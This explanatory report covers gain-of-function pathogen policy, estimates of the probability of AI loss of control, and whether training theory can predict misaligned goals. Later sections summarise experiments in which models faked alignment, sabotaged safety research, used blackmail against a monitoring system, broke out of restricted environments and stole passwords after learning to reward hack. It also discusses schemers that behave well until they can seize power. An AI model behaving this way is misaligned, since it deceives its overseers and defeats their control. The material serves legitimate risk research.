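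The US government lifted its funding pause in December 2017 and introduced a review framework for experiments expected to produce enhanced pathogens that were "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent" in people. Unlike the reactor guideline of 1 in 10,000 per year, the framework set no numerical limit, so reviewers did not have to choose between Fouchier's risk estimates and his critics'. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, asked the government to publish the reviews before the experiments began and to have senior officials approve them.

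In May 2024, the White House issued a broader policy that combined this framework with rules on research that others could misuse. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that halted federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called for the policy to be replaced.

The replacement policy came in July 2026. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that it is planned to start in mid-November. The policy denies federal funding to seven categories of experiment, including those that might help a pathogen spread or evade the immune system. A government board will review other proposals that might fall into these categories. Officials are considering how to regulate privately funded research.

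Banning whole categories of experiments removes the need to estimate a probability for each one, but somebody still has to decide which experiments belong in those categories. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, 40 projects that officials had paused in 2025 would remain paused. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The new rules also require researchers to weigh the risks and benefits of their work before they apply for funding, but the wording is so broad that researchers may not know in advance whether an experiment is allowed. Lipsitch, who had argued for stricter regulation since the first estimates, warned that the policy could be too lax or too strict.

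## Present estimates of AI loss of control

People who give probabilities for AI loss of control often have different events in mind, whereas virologists and their critics agreed on what a pandemic is and disagreed only about how likely a laboratory one was. Most of the AI figures come from personal judgement. Since 2025, several teams have built formal models like those of reactor engineers, but they still have to use opinions for many of the inputs.

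### Three degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues, at the research organisation Apollo Research, placed 12 scenarios from the literature on two scales. Severity is how many people a scenario harms and how badly, and persistence is how hard the harm is to stop. They then distinguished three degrees of loss of control:

- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it fairly easily.
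- Bounded loss of control causes great damage. People can contain it, but only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

A deviation becomes bounded loss of control when its economic damage reaches roughly the level that US agencies use to identify national-level events. Stix and colleagues did not estimate how likely any degree is.

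Suppose a forecaster thinks that the next 20 years have a 60% chance of at least a deviation, a 10% chance of at least bounded loss of control and a 1% chance of strict loss of control. A newspaper could report any of the three as the probability of "losing control of AI". Figures for human extinction are even harder to compare with the others, because they can include deaths from a weapon that people built with an obedient AI system, and they exclude every loss of control that humanity survives.

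### Personal figures and surveys

People in the AI industry call their personal estimate of the probability of disaster "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The highest figure it lists is 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

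In September 2026, the general press began covering an argument among AI company staff over extinction risk. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three of the estimates, shown below with others for comparison.

| Who | Probability | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | No date |
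| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | No date |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | 5% (median) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date |

Differences in the time period matter as much as differences in the outcome. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over a decade is about 1% a year and 70% over three years is about 33% a year. The second estimate is seven times the first, but its annual risk is about 30 times as high. The 70% estimate also assumes that governments and companies do nothing to slow down, so Hubinger and Williams may disagree less than they appear to.

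Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, described an event closer to strict loss of control. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He gave no number there. Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the risk at 10–20%, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

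Surveys collect many such judgements, but the result depends on who answers. In the 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% on nearly the same question among people attending an event at Harvard University. They had chosen to attend an event on the subject, the wording was slightly different, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023.

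A single group's answers can also change with the wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI researchers give substantially different forecasts when survey organisers describe the same kind of milestone differently.

In a forecasting tournament published in 2023, superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-term questions, put the risk at about a tenth of the specialists' estimate. Their record is a reason to listen to them, but it comes from predicting events that happen often enough for forecasts to be scored. The specialists know more about AI, but nobody has tested their forecasts of disasters either.

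*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in several rounds in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed over a million people or cost over $100 billion, so a purely financial loss could qualify. Separate chances of this size add up quickly. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would exceed 85%. The risks overlap, which lowers that figure.

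*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People can hold this policy preference even if their estimates of the risk differ widely.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports how 241 language models answered the 2023 survey question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. The models mostly named loss of control as the most likely cause. Kauk thinks they probably echo their training data, which includes published polls of experts. If so, 241 similar answers are hardly better evidence than one, just as extra pumps add little safety when a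 single fault can stop them all.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tried to show the reasoning behind a personal estimate. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that make plans and understand how power would help carry them out. He divided the path from such systems to a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

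| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
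| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe here means a drastic and lasting reduction in the potential value of humanity's future. The fourth row is closer to loss of control in the broad sense, so the same calculation gives about 14% for a very costly loss of control and 5% for a permanent one.

Carlsmith gave reasons for each number but had no failure rates to base them on. The third step, for example, depends on what goals training produces, which Carlsmith later examined in work on scheming. For the fifth step, Carlsmith argued that a system seeking power would need money, computing power and people or machines to act for it, and that humans would resist. Early failures might lead to recalls, bans or treaties, as nuclear accidents led countries to build fewer reactors. But AI might improve too fast for people to learn from failures, cautious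 companies might lose business to reckless ones, and a system might behave well until it could seize power safely. A reader might conclude from these arguments that the probability is neither 1% nor 99%, but couldn't tell from them whether it is 20% or 40%.

By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the individual steps can produce an increase of this size, since raising each of the first five probabilities by about a seventh (from 40% to 46%, for example) is enough to reach 10%. Larger disagreements compound in the same way, and reviewers who used the same six steps got results that differed by a factor of about a million.

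The steps leave out other routes to disaster, as Carlsmith acknowledges. For example, the calculation does not count cases where people gradually hand decisions to AI systems that are not seeking power, and then cannot take them back. The product is therefore too low as an estimate of all loss of control, even if every number in it is right. A scenario tree from 2023 was meant to cover every kind of AI catastrophe, assuming that AI matching humans across the board arrives by 2070. It gave about a 6% probability of an irreversible catastrophe through loss of control and another 6% for one without it. But its starting point came from public forecasts, so the wider coverage did not bring better evidence.

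Another objection is that the steps depend on each other. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and if it is not, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The true probability that all three happen is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, or 36.5%. Carlsmith's method allows for this, because forecasters estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. In this example, a forecaster who used it correctly would give 50%, 82% and 89%. But few people could make such adjustments accurately in their heads.

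The number of steps can also affect the result, because people hesitate to call any step nearly certain. Six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%, while twelve multiply to 7%. Carlsmith warned about multi-step arguments and discussed their problems in an appendix. A forecaster can also compare the product with a direct judgement of the whole event and look for the reason if they differ. This may catch a mistake, but both figures are still opinions.

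### Comparison classes

Forecasters can also take a class of similar events and ask how often they ended badly, but it is hard to choose the class. No earlier technology has taken control away from humanity, which is reassuring if AI is one more technology, though the record is short. If a historian counted 60 major technologies, the rule for records with no events would only rule out rates above 3/60, or 5% per technology. A list of 600 would lower the limit to 0.5% without any change in AI itself.

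Carlsmith also gives a reason to doubt that earlier technologies are a good guide. Unlike radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but has no aims, an AI system with its own aims might try to spread or to outwit the people containing it.

Comparing AI instead to a new, more intelligent species is alarming, because the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans. Carlsmith finds this argument suggestive but weak. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to guide human evolution, whereas developers choose how to train AI systems and where to use them. The two comparisons support opposite conclusions, and choosing between them requires knowledge of how AI systems work.

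### Nuclear methods without failure rates

Reactor engineers got around this problem by breaking an accident down into component failures that had happened before. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is difficult for AI. An engineer can draw a power grid as generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts like this. An AI system can also find new ways to fail, and retraining can change how it makes decisions. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

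Wisakanto and colleagues kept the nuclear practice of tracing paths from a hazard to a harm, but replaced exact probabilities with broad bands that span orders of magnitude. Assessors work through a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can reach, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each rating. As Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) summarise the approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the probability of a harmful scenario is

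P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

For loss of control, the middle term would have to include the chance that the system itself uses the capability against its overseers. Ranges reflect the uncertainty better than a figure like 12.8%, but they widen quickly when multiplied. If each of the three terms lies between 1% and 10%, the product could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000.

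Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI developed a more detailed method with six steps. Analysts choose a scenario, break it into measurable factors, and estimate the risk without AI. They then choose indicators, such as test scores, and ask experts how AI with those scores would change each factor. Finally, they combine the answers in a simulation.

Cyberattacks illustrate the method. Suppose 50 criminal groups each attack small companies 20 times a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The annual damage is 50 × 20 × 0.05 × $200,000, or $10 million. If experts think a new AI model would double the number of attempts and raise the success rate to 8%, the estimated damage rises to $32 million.

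SaferAI began with cyberattacks because AI was already increasing this risk. The risk is also easier to measure because analysts have some data on attacks without AI, and security specialists share a standard list of the steps in an attack. Even so, one scenario took nine cybersecurity experts, eight weeks and about $10,000. SaferAI also tried using language models in place of experts.

Murray and colleagues also intend the method to cover loss of control, but it is not obvious how its third step would apply. People cannot lose control of AI in a world without AI, so analysts have no earlier rate to adjust. SaferAI has since adopted a more qualitative approach to this risk.

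Touzet and colleagues stress that a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate. A high score on a hacking test shows that a model could break into a computer, but not how often it would do so or what would happen next.

Some analysts use Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each event's probability depends on the events that point to it. A network can show that two safeguards share a weakness, such as when the same deceptive model could fool both. But each event needs a probability for every combination of its causes, so an event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities and one with ten needs 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, such as attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other.

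### A simulation of published guesses

A simulation published in June 2026 estimated a 12.8% probability of losing control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. It used a bow-tie diagram, which has a fault tree on the left, the feared event in the middle and an event tree on the right. The fault tree contained six threats, such as an AI system that deceives its developers, and two or three barriers against each. The inputs came from expert opinions in the literature, including Carlsmith's report and surveys of AI researchers. The analysts often had to infer numbers from sources that gave none.

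The threat of deception, for example, had a starting probability of 20%. Its three barriers were training the system to accept correction, monitoring it, and methods of aligning more capable systems. The most likely failure probabilities for these barriers were 60%, 50% and 45%, respectively, so the path contributed 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45, or 2.7%. Calculating all six paths this way and adding the results gives 12.4%, close to the published estimate.

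The simulation then drew each of the 23 inputs at random from a range around its most likely value and repeated the calculation 1,000 times. This shows how uncertainty about the inputs affects the total, but it adds no evidence about AI. The interval is narrow because the simulation drew each input separately, so a high value for one usually offset a low value for another. If the experts were too optimistic or too pessimistic about everything at once, the errors would not cancel. The total is 4% with every input at the bottom of its range and 30% with every input at the top.

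The simulation also assumed that barriers fail independently. If the barriers on each path failed together as often as their individual probabilities allow, the same most likely values would give 38% instead of 12.4%. About a fifth of the total came from people misusing AI that still obeyed them, which most definitions of loss of control would exclude.

The analysts built their result from expert estimates, so it was very unlikely to differ much from such estimates, though they found the agreement encouraging.

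### What the models still lack

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to list what AI risk models lack. The most serious gap is validation. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes in AI risk models have not happened, and analysts have few well-documented near misses. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show that an untested model is valid, yet the models exist to help people avoid the events that would test them.

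Most current risk models also treat their inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. Correcting this takes a lot of work, since five inputs have 10 pairs that might be linked and ten inputs have 45. Analysts can also study only some of the possible scenarios, so many estimates are lower limits. This problem is worst for loss of control, which has no historical cases to suggest what a full list of scenarios would contain and no standard list of steps like the one for cyberattacks.

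The workshop produced some partial remedies. Analysts can vary an input to see whether the answer depends on it, test single steps with controlled experiments, and record their assumptions so they notice when one becomes outdated. They can also build several models with different structures and compare the results. But models can agree just because they share inputs, and Jackson and colleagues accept that internal consistency does not make a model accurate.

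### Do weak numbers help?

Supporters of rough estimates argue that people have to act on some view of the risk, stated or not. The mathematician Gowers (2026) reasons in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This argument works whether the total risk is 5% or 50%, but it requires the total to be at least 0.1%, and the size of the reduction is as much a guess as the risk itself.

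Numerical estimates also make mistakes easier to find. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in cyber damage and no rise occurs, the modelers know it needs correcting. A warning of "significantly" more damage is much harder to refute. But for loss of control, this advantage is mostly theoretical until someone derives predictions about smaller, more frequent events.

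Other critics share Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that putting a number on a guess makes it more convincing. Shendruk (2026) raises it about the figure "10%" in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. The software engineer Gold (2026) adds in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that no field has a record of predicting extinctions. Participants in the 2026 workshop similarly worried that detailed models can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor.

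The history of reactors supports both sides. The experts' 1957 guess could have given false reassurance, whereas Rasmussen's calculation, though imperfect, identified the right kind of accident. But Rasmussen's team had failure records for pumps and valves, and models of AI loss of control have no similar data.

How good an estimate has to be depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a lower limit may be enough to choose between precautions, and that the same precaution can help most in two models with very different totals. Certifying that a system is safe requires a much better estimate. Carlsmith's original 5% is about 1 in 1,000 per year when spread evenly over the years to 2070, which is ten times the guideline for core damage at a reactor. A developer who wanted to show that the risk was below that guideline would need evidence for each small probability in the calculation,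 not just lower guesses.

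## Whether a theory of training could give probabilities of misaligned goals

In the third of the six steps, Carlsmith had to judge how hard it is to build AI systems that never seek power in unintended ways. He had no theory of what goals training produces. If researchers understood training as well as astronomers understand the motion of asteroids, they could calculate how often it produces a misaligned goal, which is a goal that an AI system pursues but its developers did not intend.

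Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, long calculations with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training usually starts with random parameters. A program runs the network on some examples, measures its error, called the loss, and calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the whole process many thousands of times. Most training methods are versions of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random batch of examples for each step.

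Many settings of a model's parameters reach about the same loss but produce different behavior in new situations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a video-game agent that earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Either rule would have earned the full reward in training. A training method's inductive bias is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, and a theory of misaligned goals would have to explain this bias.

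### Measuring a goal

A usable theory must define goals in a way that researchers can measure. It must then give the probability that a particular training method and dataset will produce each kind of goal, and its predictions must hold for models that the researchers did not use to build the theory.

There has been some progress on the definition. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, measured how far a model pursues whatever its grader rewards. The grader is the program or model that scores answers. The team made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles about coding style. One copy read that graders reward style *f* and that another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the alternative. The other copy read the opposite. The measure is

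grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader rewards *f* − rate of *f* when the grader rewards the alternative.

If the first copy uses style *f* 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap.

The gap tended to grow during a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. To check the measure, the team applied it to an open model that another group had trained to cheat on tests, and found a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The team also trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

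This measures only one kind of goal, and it can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim.

### Counting possible goals

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith examined whether training might produce a schemer, a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Much of the case for expecting schemers is a counting argument. Almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to behave well during training, but a model that behaves well for the intended reasons needs a fairly specific goal. More of the possible high-scoring models are therefore schemers than non-schemers, so training should be more likely to produce a schemer, other things equal. Carlsmith preferred a looser version, which is only that the possibility deserves substantial weight because there are many ways to end up with a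 schemer.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot learn. Their example is a network trained on 992 of the 100 million addition problems with four-digit numbers, which have 19,999 possible answers. Of all the functions that get those 992 problems right, the share that also gets more than half of the others right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. By that reasoning, the network should almost certainly have failed on new problems, but it learned to add.

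Other researchers have made "poisoned" networks by rewarding them for failing on examples outside the training set. These networks score nearly perfectly on the training set but no better than chance on other examples. Ordinary training could produce such a network but almost never does.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less". Their reply to the counting argument does not support such a low figure, because refuting an argument for a high probability is not evidence for a low one. They also briefly give other reasons, such as that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. But they do not calculate 0.1% from these reasons.

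The counting argument fails to give a probability because the answer depends on how one counts. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Someone draws a random straight line across a circle, from edge to edge. The chance that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle is undefined until we know how the line is drawn. It is 1/3 if the person picks the two ends at random, 1/4 if they pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, and 1/2 under a third method.

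Suppose that one intended goal and 999 unintended ones all earn full marks in training.

| Chance of the intended goal, relative to each other goal | Probability that training produces it |
|---|---|
| One-tenth | 0.01% |
| Equal | 0.1% |
| 1,000 times | 50% |
| 1 million times | 99.9% |

The number of goals is the same in every row, so the count alone cannot tell us which row is right.

Readers who replied to Belrose and Pope online proposed weighting each solution by its simplicity. Simple functions correspond to more parameter settings than complicated ones, so a weighted count correctly implies that networks learn to add. These readers still expected most of the weight to fall on misaligned goals. One critic pointed to the coin game, where moving the coin in a few per cent of training rounds was enough to make the agent seek it, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted.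 This is good evidence that training favours sensible rules over strange ones, but weaker evidence about schemers, because a capable schemer would also go for the coin in every training round, wherever it was.

### Solutions in proportion to their volume

One way to settle how to count is to measure how much of the space of possible parameters each solution occupies. If training picks at random among the settings that fit the data, a solution with twice the volume is twice as likely. In the language of Bayesian statistics,

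P(*f* | *S*) = P(*S* | *f*) × P(*f*) / P(*S*),

where *S* is the training data and P(*f*) is the probability that a network with random parameters computes the function *f*. If P(*S* | *f*) is 1 for functions that fit the data and 0 for the rest, the formula simply gives each function's share of the settings that fit. Suppose 3 in a million random networks add correctly, 1 in a million has memorised the training problems, and no others fit. Training would then produce a network that can add 75% of the time.

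Real training comes fairly close to random sampling on simple tasks. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports that two versions of SGD found particular true-or-false functions about as often as random sampling would. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared the probabilities of finding a function by SGD and by random sampling, and found a strong correlation across a range of networks and datasets. The random-sampling probability heavily favoured simple functions with few errors, which explains why networks usually learn to add. Smaller differences remained, depending on the training method's settings.

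There are theoretical reasons for the differences. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would sample in the Bayesian way if the randomness in its steps were constant and equally strong in every direction. In practice, the randomness is stronger in some directions than in others. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, therefore think the exact version of the hypothesis is probably false for real networks. They find it more plausible that volume determines which broad region of solutions training reaches, but not where in that region it ends up.

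They also estimated volumes directly. A poisoned image classifier occupied less volume than a normal one, as the hypothesis implies. For Pythia 31M, a very small language model, they estimated a one in 10^360,000,000 chance that random parameters would give nearly the same behaviour.

Comparing the probabilities of two goals would be hard with numbers like this. To establish that one goal is ten times as likely as another, researchers would have to know the difference between two such exponents to within about 1. Scherlis and Belrose found that the simplest estimate is usually too low by millions of orders of magnitude, and they do not know how close their improved estimate is to the truth. A comparison could still work if the errors were the same for both goals and so cancelled out, as the accident rate did in Gryphon's comparison of virus strains.

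They suggest that future work take a more direct approach and measure the share of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour. If the behaviour were a misaligned goal, that share would be almost exactly the probability a risk analyst needs.

### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour, as they do in neural networks. The theory assigns each solution a free energy, which for large amounts of data is approximately

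*F* = *nL* + *λ* log *n*.

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the solution's average loss per example, and *λ* is its learning coefficient. The logarithm is natural. Solutions with lower free energy are more probable, and the odds of solution A against solution B are e^(*F*_B − *F*_A).

The learning coefficient, *λ*, describes how precisely the parameters must be set to keep the loss close to the solution's. The volume of nearby settings whose loss is within *ε* of the solution's shrinks roughly like *ε*^*λ* as *ε* gets smaller. If the data fix all *d* parameters, *λ* is usually *d*/2. Each direction in which the parameters can move without changing the loss lowers *λ*. For example, if a network has two parameters but only their sum matters, *λ* is 1/2 instead of 1.

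Suppose a network can learn a rough rule with a loss of 0.12 and a learning coefficient of 10, or an exact rule with a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 50.

| Training examples | Free energy of the rough rule | Free energy of the exact rule | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 189 | 445 | Rough |
| 10,000 | 1,292 | 1,461 | Rough |
| 20,000 | 2,499 | 2,495 | Exact |
| 100,000 | 12,115 | 10,576 | Exact |

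With few examples, the rough rule is more probable because many more parameter settings produce it. As examples accumulate, the more accurate rule's lower loss outweighs this advantage. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies similar ideas to grokking, in which a network first memorises its examples and learns the general rule much later.

The switch is abrupt. With 19,000 examples, the odds are more than a million to one in favour of the rough rule, and with 20,000 they are nearly 50 to 1 in favour of the exact one. If the exact rule's coefficient were 55 instead of 50, the odds at 20,000 examples would still favour the rough rule by more than 10¹⁹ to 1. A modest error in an input can therefore change the calculated probability from almost 1 to almost 0.

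If an honest model and a schemer have the same loss, the *nL* terms in the formula cancel out, and the odds depend only on the two learning coefficients. *Patterning* (2026) states the general principle that, among solutions with equal loss, the one with the lower coefficient is favoured. With a million training examples, a difference of 1 between the coefficients gives odds of a million to one. But researchers can only estimate the coefficient of a solution they already have, so they would need both an honest model and a schemer before they could compare the two.

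The coefficients are also hard to calculate. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only upper bounds for some solutions of three-layer networks. For language models, researchers estimate the coefficients by making random changes to the parameters and measuring the loss.

These estimates have tracked stages of learning in small language models, and researchers have applied related methods to models with up to 9 billion parameters. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran a stricter test on Pythia-1B, a language model that its developers saved at 154 points during training. They disabled parts of the network to find which ones match opening and closing brackets. They also measured how sensitive the model's predictions were to changes in the parameters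 of each of its 144 parts.

When a part of the model became more important for matching brackets, the model's predictions tended to become more sensitive to that part's parameters. The median correlation was 0.51, though much of it came from a trend across the whole model. This result used a simpler measure of sensitivity than the learning coefficient. The usual method of estimating the coefficient changed parameters by several times their own size, so the altered model no longer made the same predictions. The theory has so far helped describe what language models have learned, but forecasting which goal a model will learn would be much harder.

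### The same training with a different random seed

A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. If training samples from many possible solutions, runs with different seeds should sometimes give different results.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models trained with different seeds. The models' predictions became more alike early in training, then diverged, and later slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster, and the smallest never did. This is encouraging for a theory of large models, at least for their average behaviour.

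Individual traits vary more from seed to seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset) made models more harmful in every case. But in the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), three seeds gave similar results for some biases in reasoning, but for others one seed gave almost no bias and another gave a strong one.

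### Misalignment from narrow training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to give users insecure code without warning them. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that it wanted to take over the world. This effect is called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had selected because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

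Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, each with two seeds. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and asked both to complete 240 sentences. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code described ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

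Only two of the 12 models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others did so with only one seed. The insecure version of Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 points worse on a ten-point scale with one seed, a difference that could have been chance, and 2.06 points worse with the other.

The length of training mattered too. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping earlier would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the coding task. A theory would therefore have to account for the model, the data, the seed and the number of steps.

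*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models that were first trained on different mixtures of text about AI. Some behaved much better than others before narrow fine-tuning, but all four became misaligned after it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found models that had the same misalignment rate on Betley's eight questions but misbehaved in different ways, so the rate alone is not enough to identify a model's goal.

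### Misalignment after reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The model can learn to reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by making a program exit before anyone can test it. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to reward hack went on to sabotage safety research, pretend to be aligned and reason about harmful goals. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable largely prevented these other behaviors, although the model still reward hacked.

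In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and gave the model hints about how to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost 100% of the time. These models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on an average of ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model would frame a colleague or use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. Models told that cheating was acceptable scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

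The team also tried to protect a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, but after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than before, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55. When other documents linked reward hacking to a particular view of ethics, a connection the model had not already learned, the model adopted that view after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that this kind of training can create new associations more easily than it can override old ones. They reached this explanation after seeing the results, and it still needs testing on other models.

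Other attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result had mixed success. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found low rates of misalignment on most of their tests and no measurable benefit from telling the model that cheating was acceptable. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned to cheat but did not become broadly misaligned.

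A later Anthropic experiment gave yet another result. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulated hacking tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and attacked other organisations' computers to obtain an answer key. It never did so before this training. But when a test had no clear grader, the model appeared aligned, and the team found no sign of sabotage or self-preservation.

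Reward hacking has led to broad misalignment in some experiments, to a dangerous pursuit of reward in another, and to little beyond cheating in a third. The models and training methods differed, and no existing theory explains which differences mattered. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) found that models could learn to cheat when only 1% of the examples in an earlier stage of training showed cheating, and could then cheat again during reinforcement learning.

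### Forecasts made before training

Several teams have tried to predict such results from the data before training a model. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of such predictions that covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. Each question is whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase one kind of misbehaviour, such as flattery or deception.

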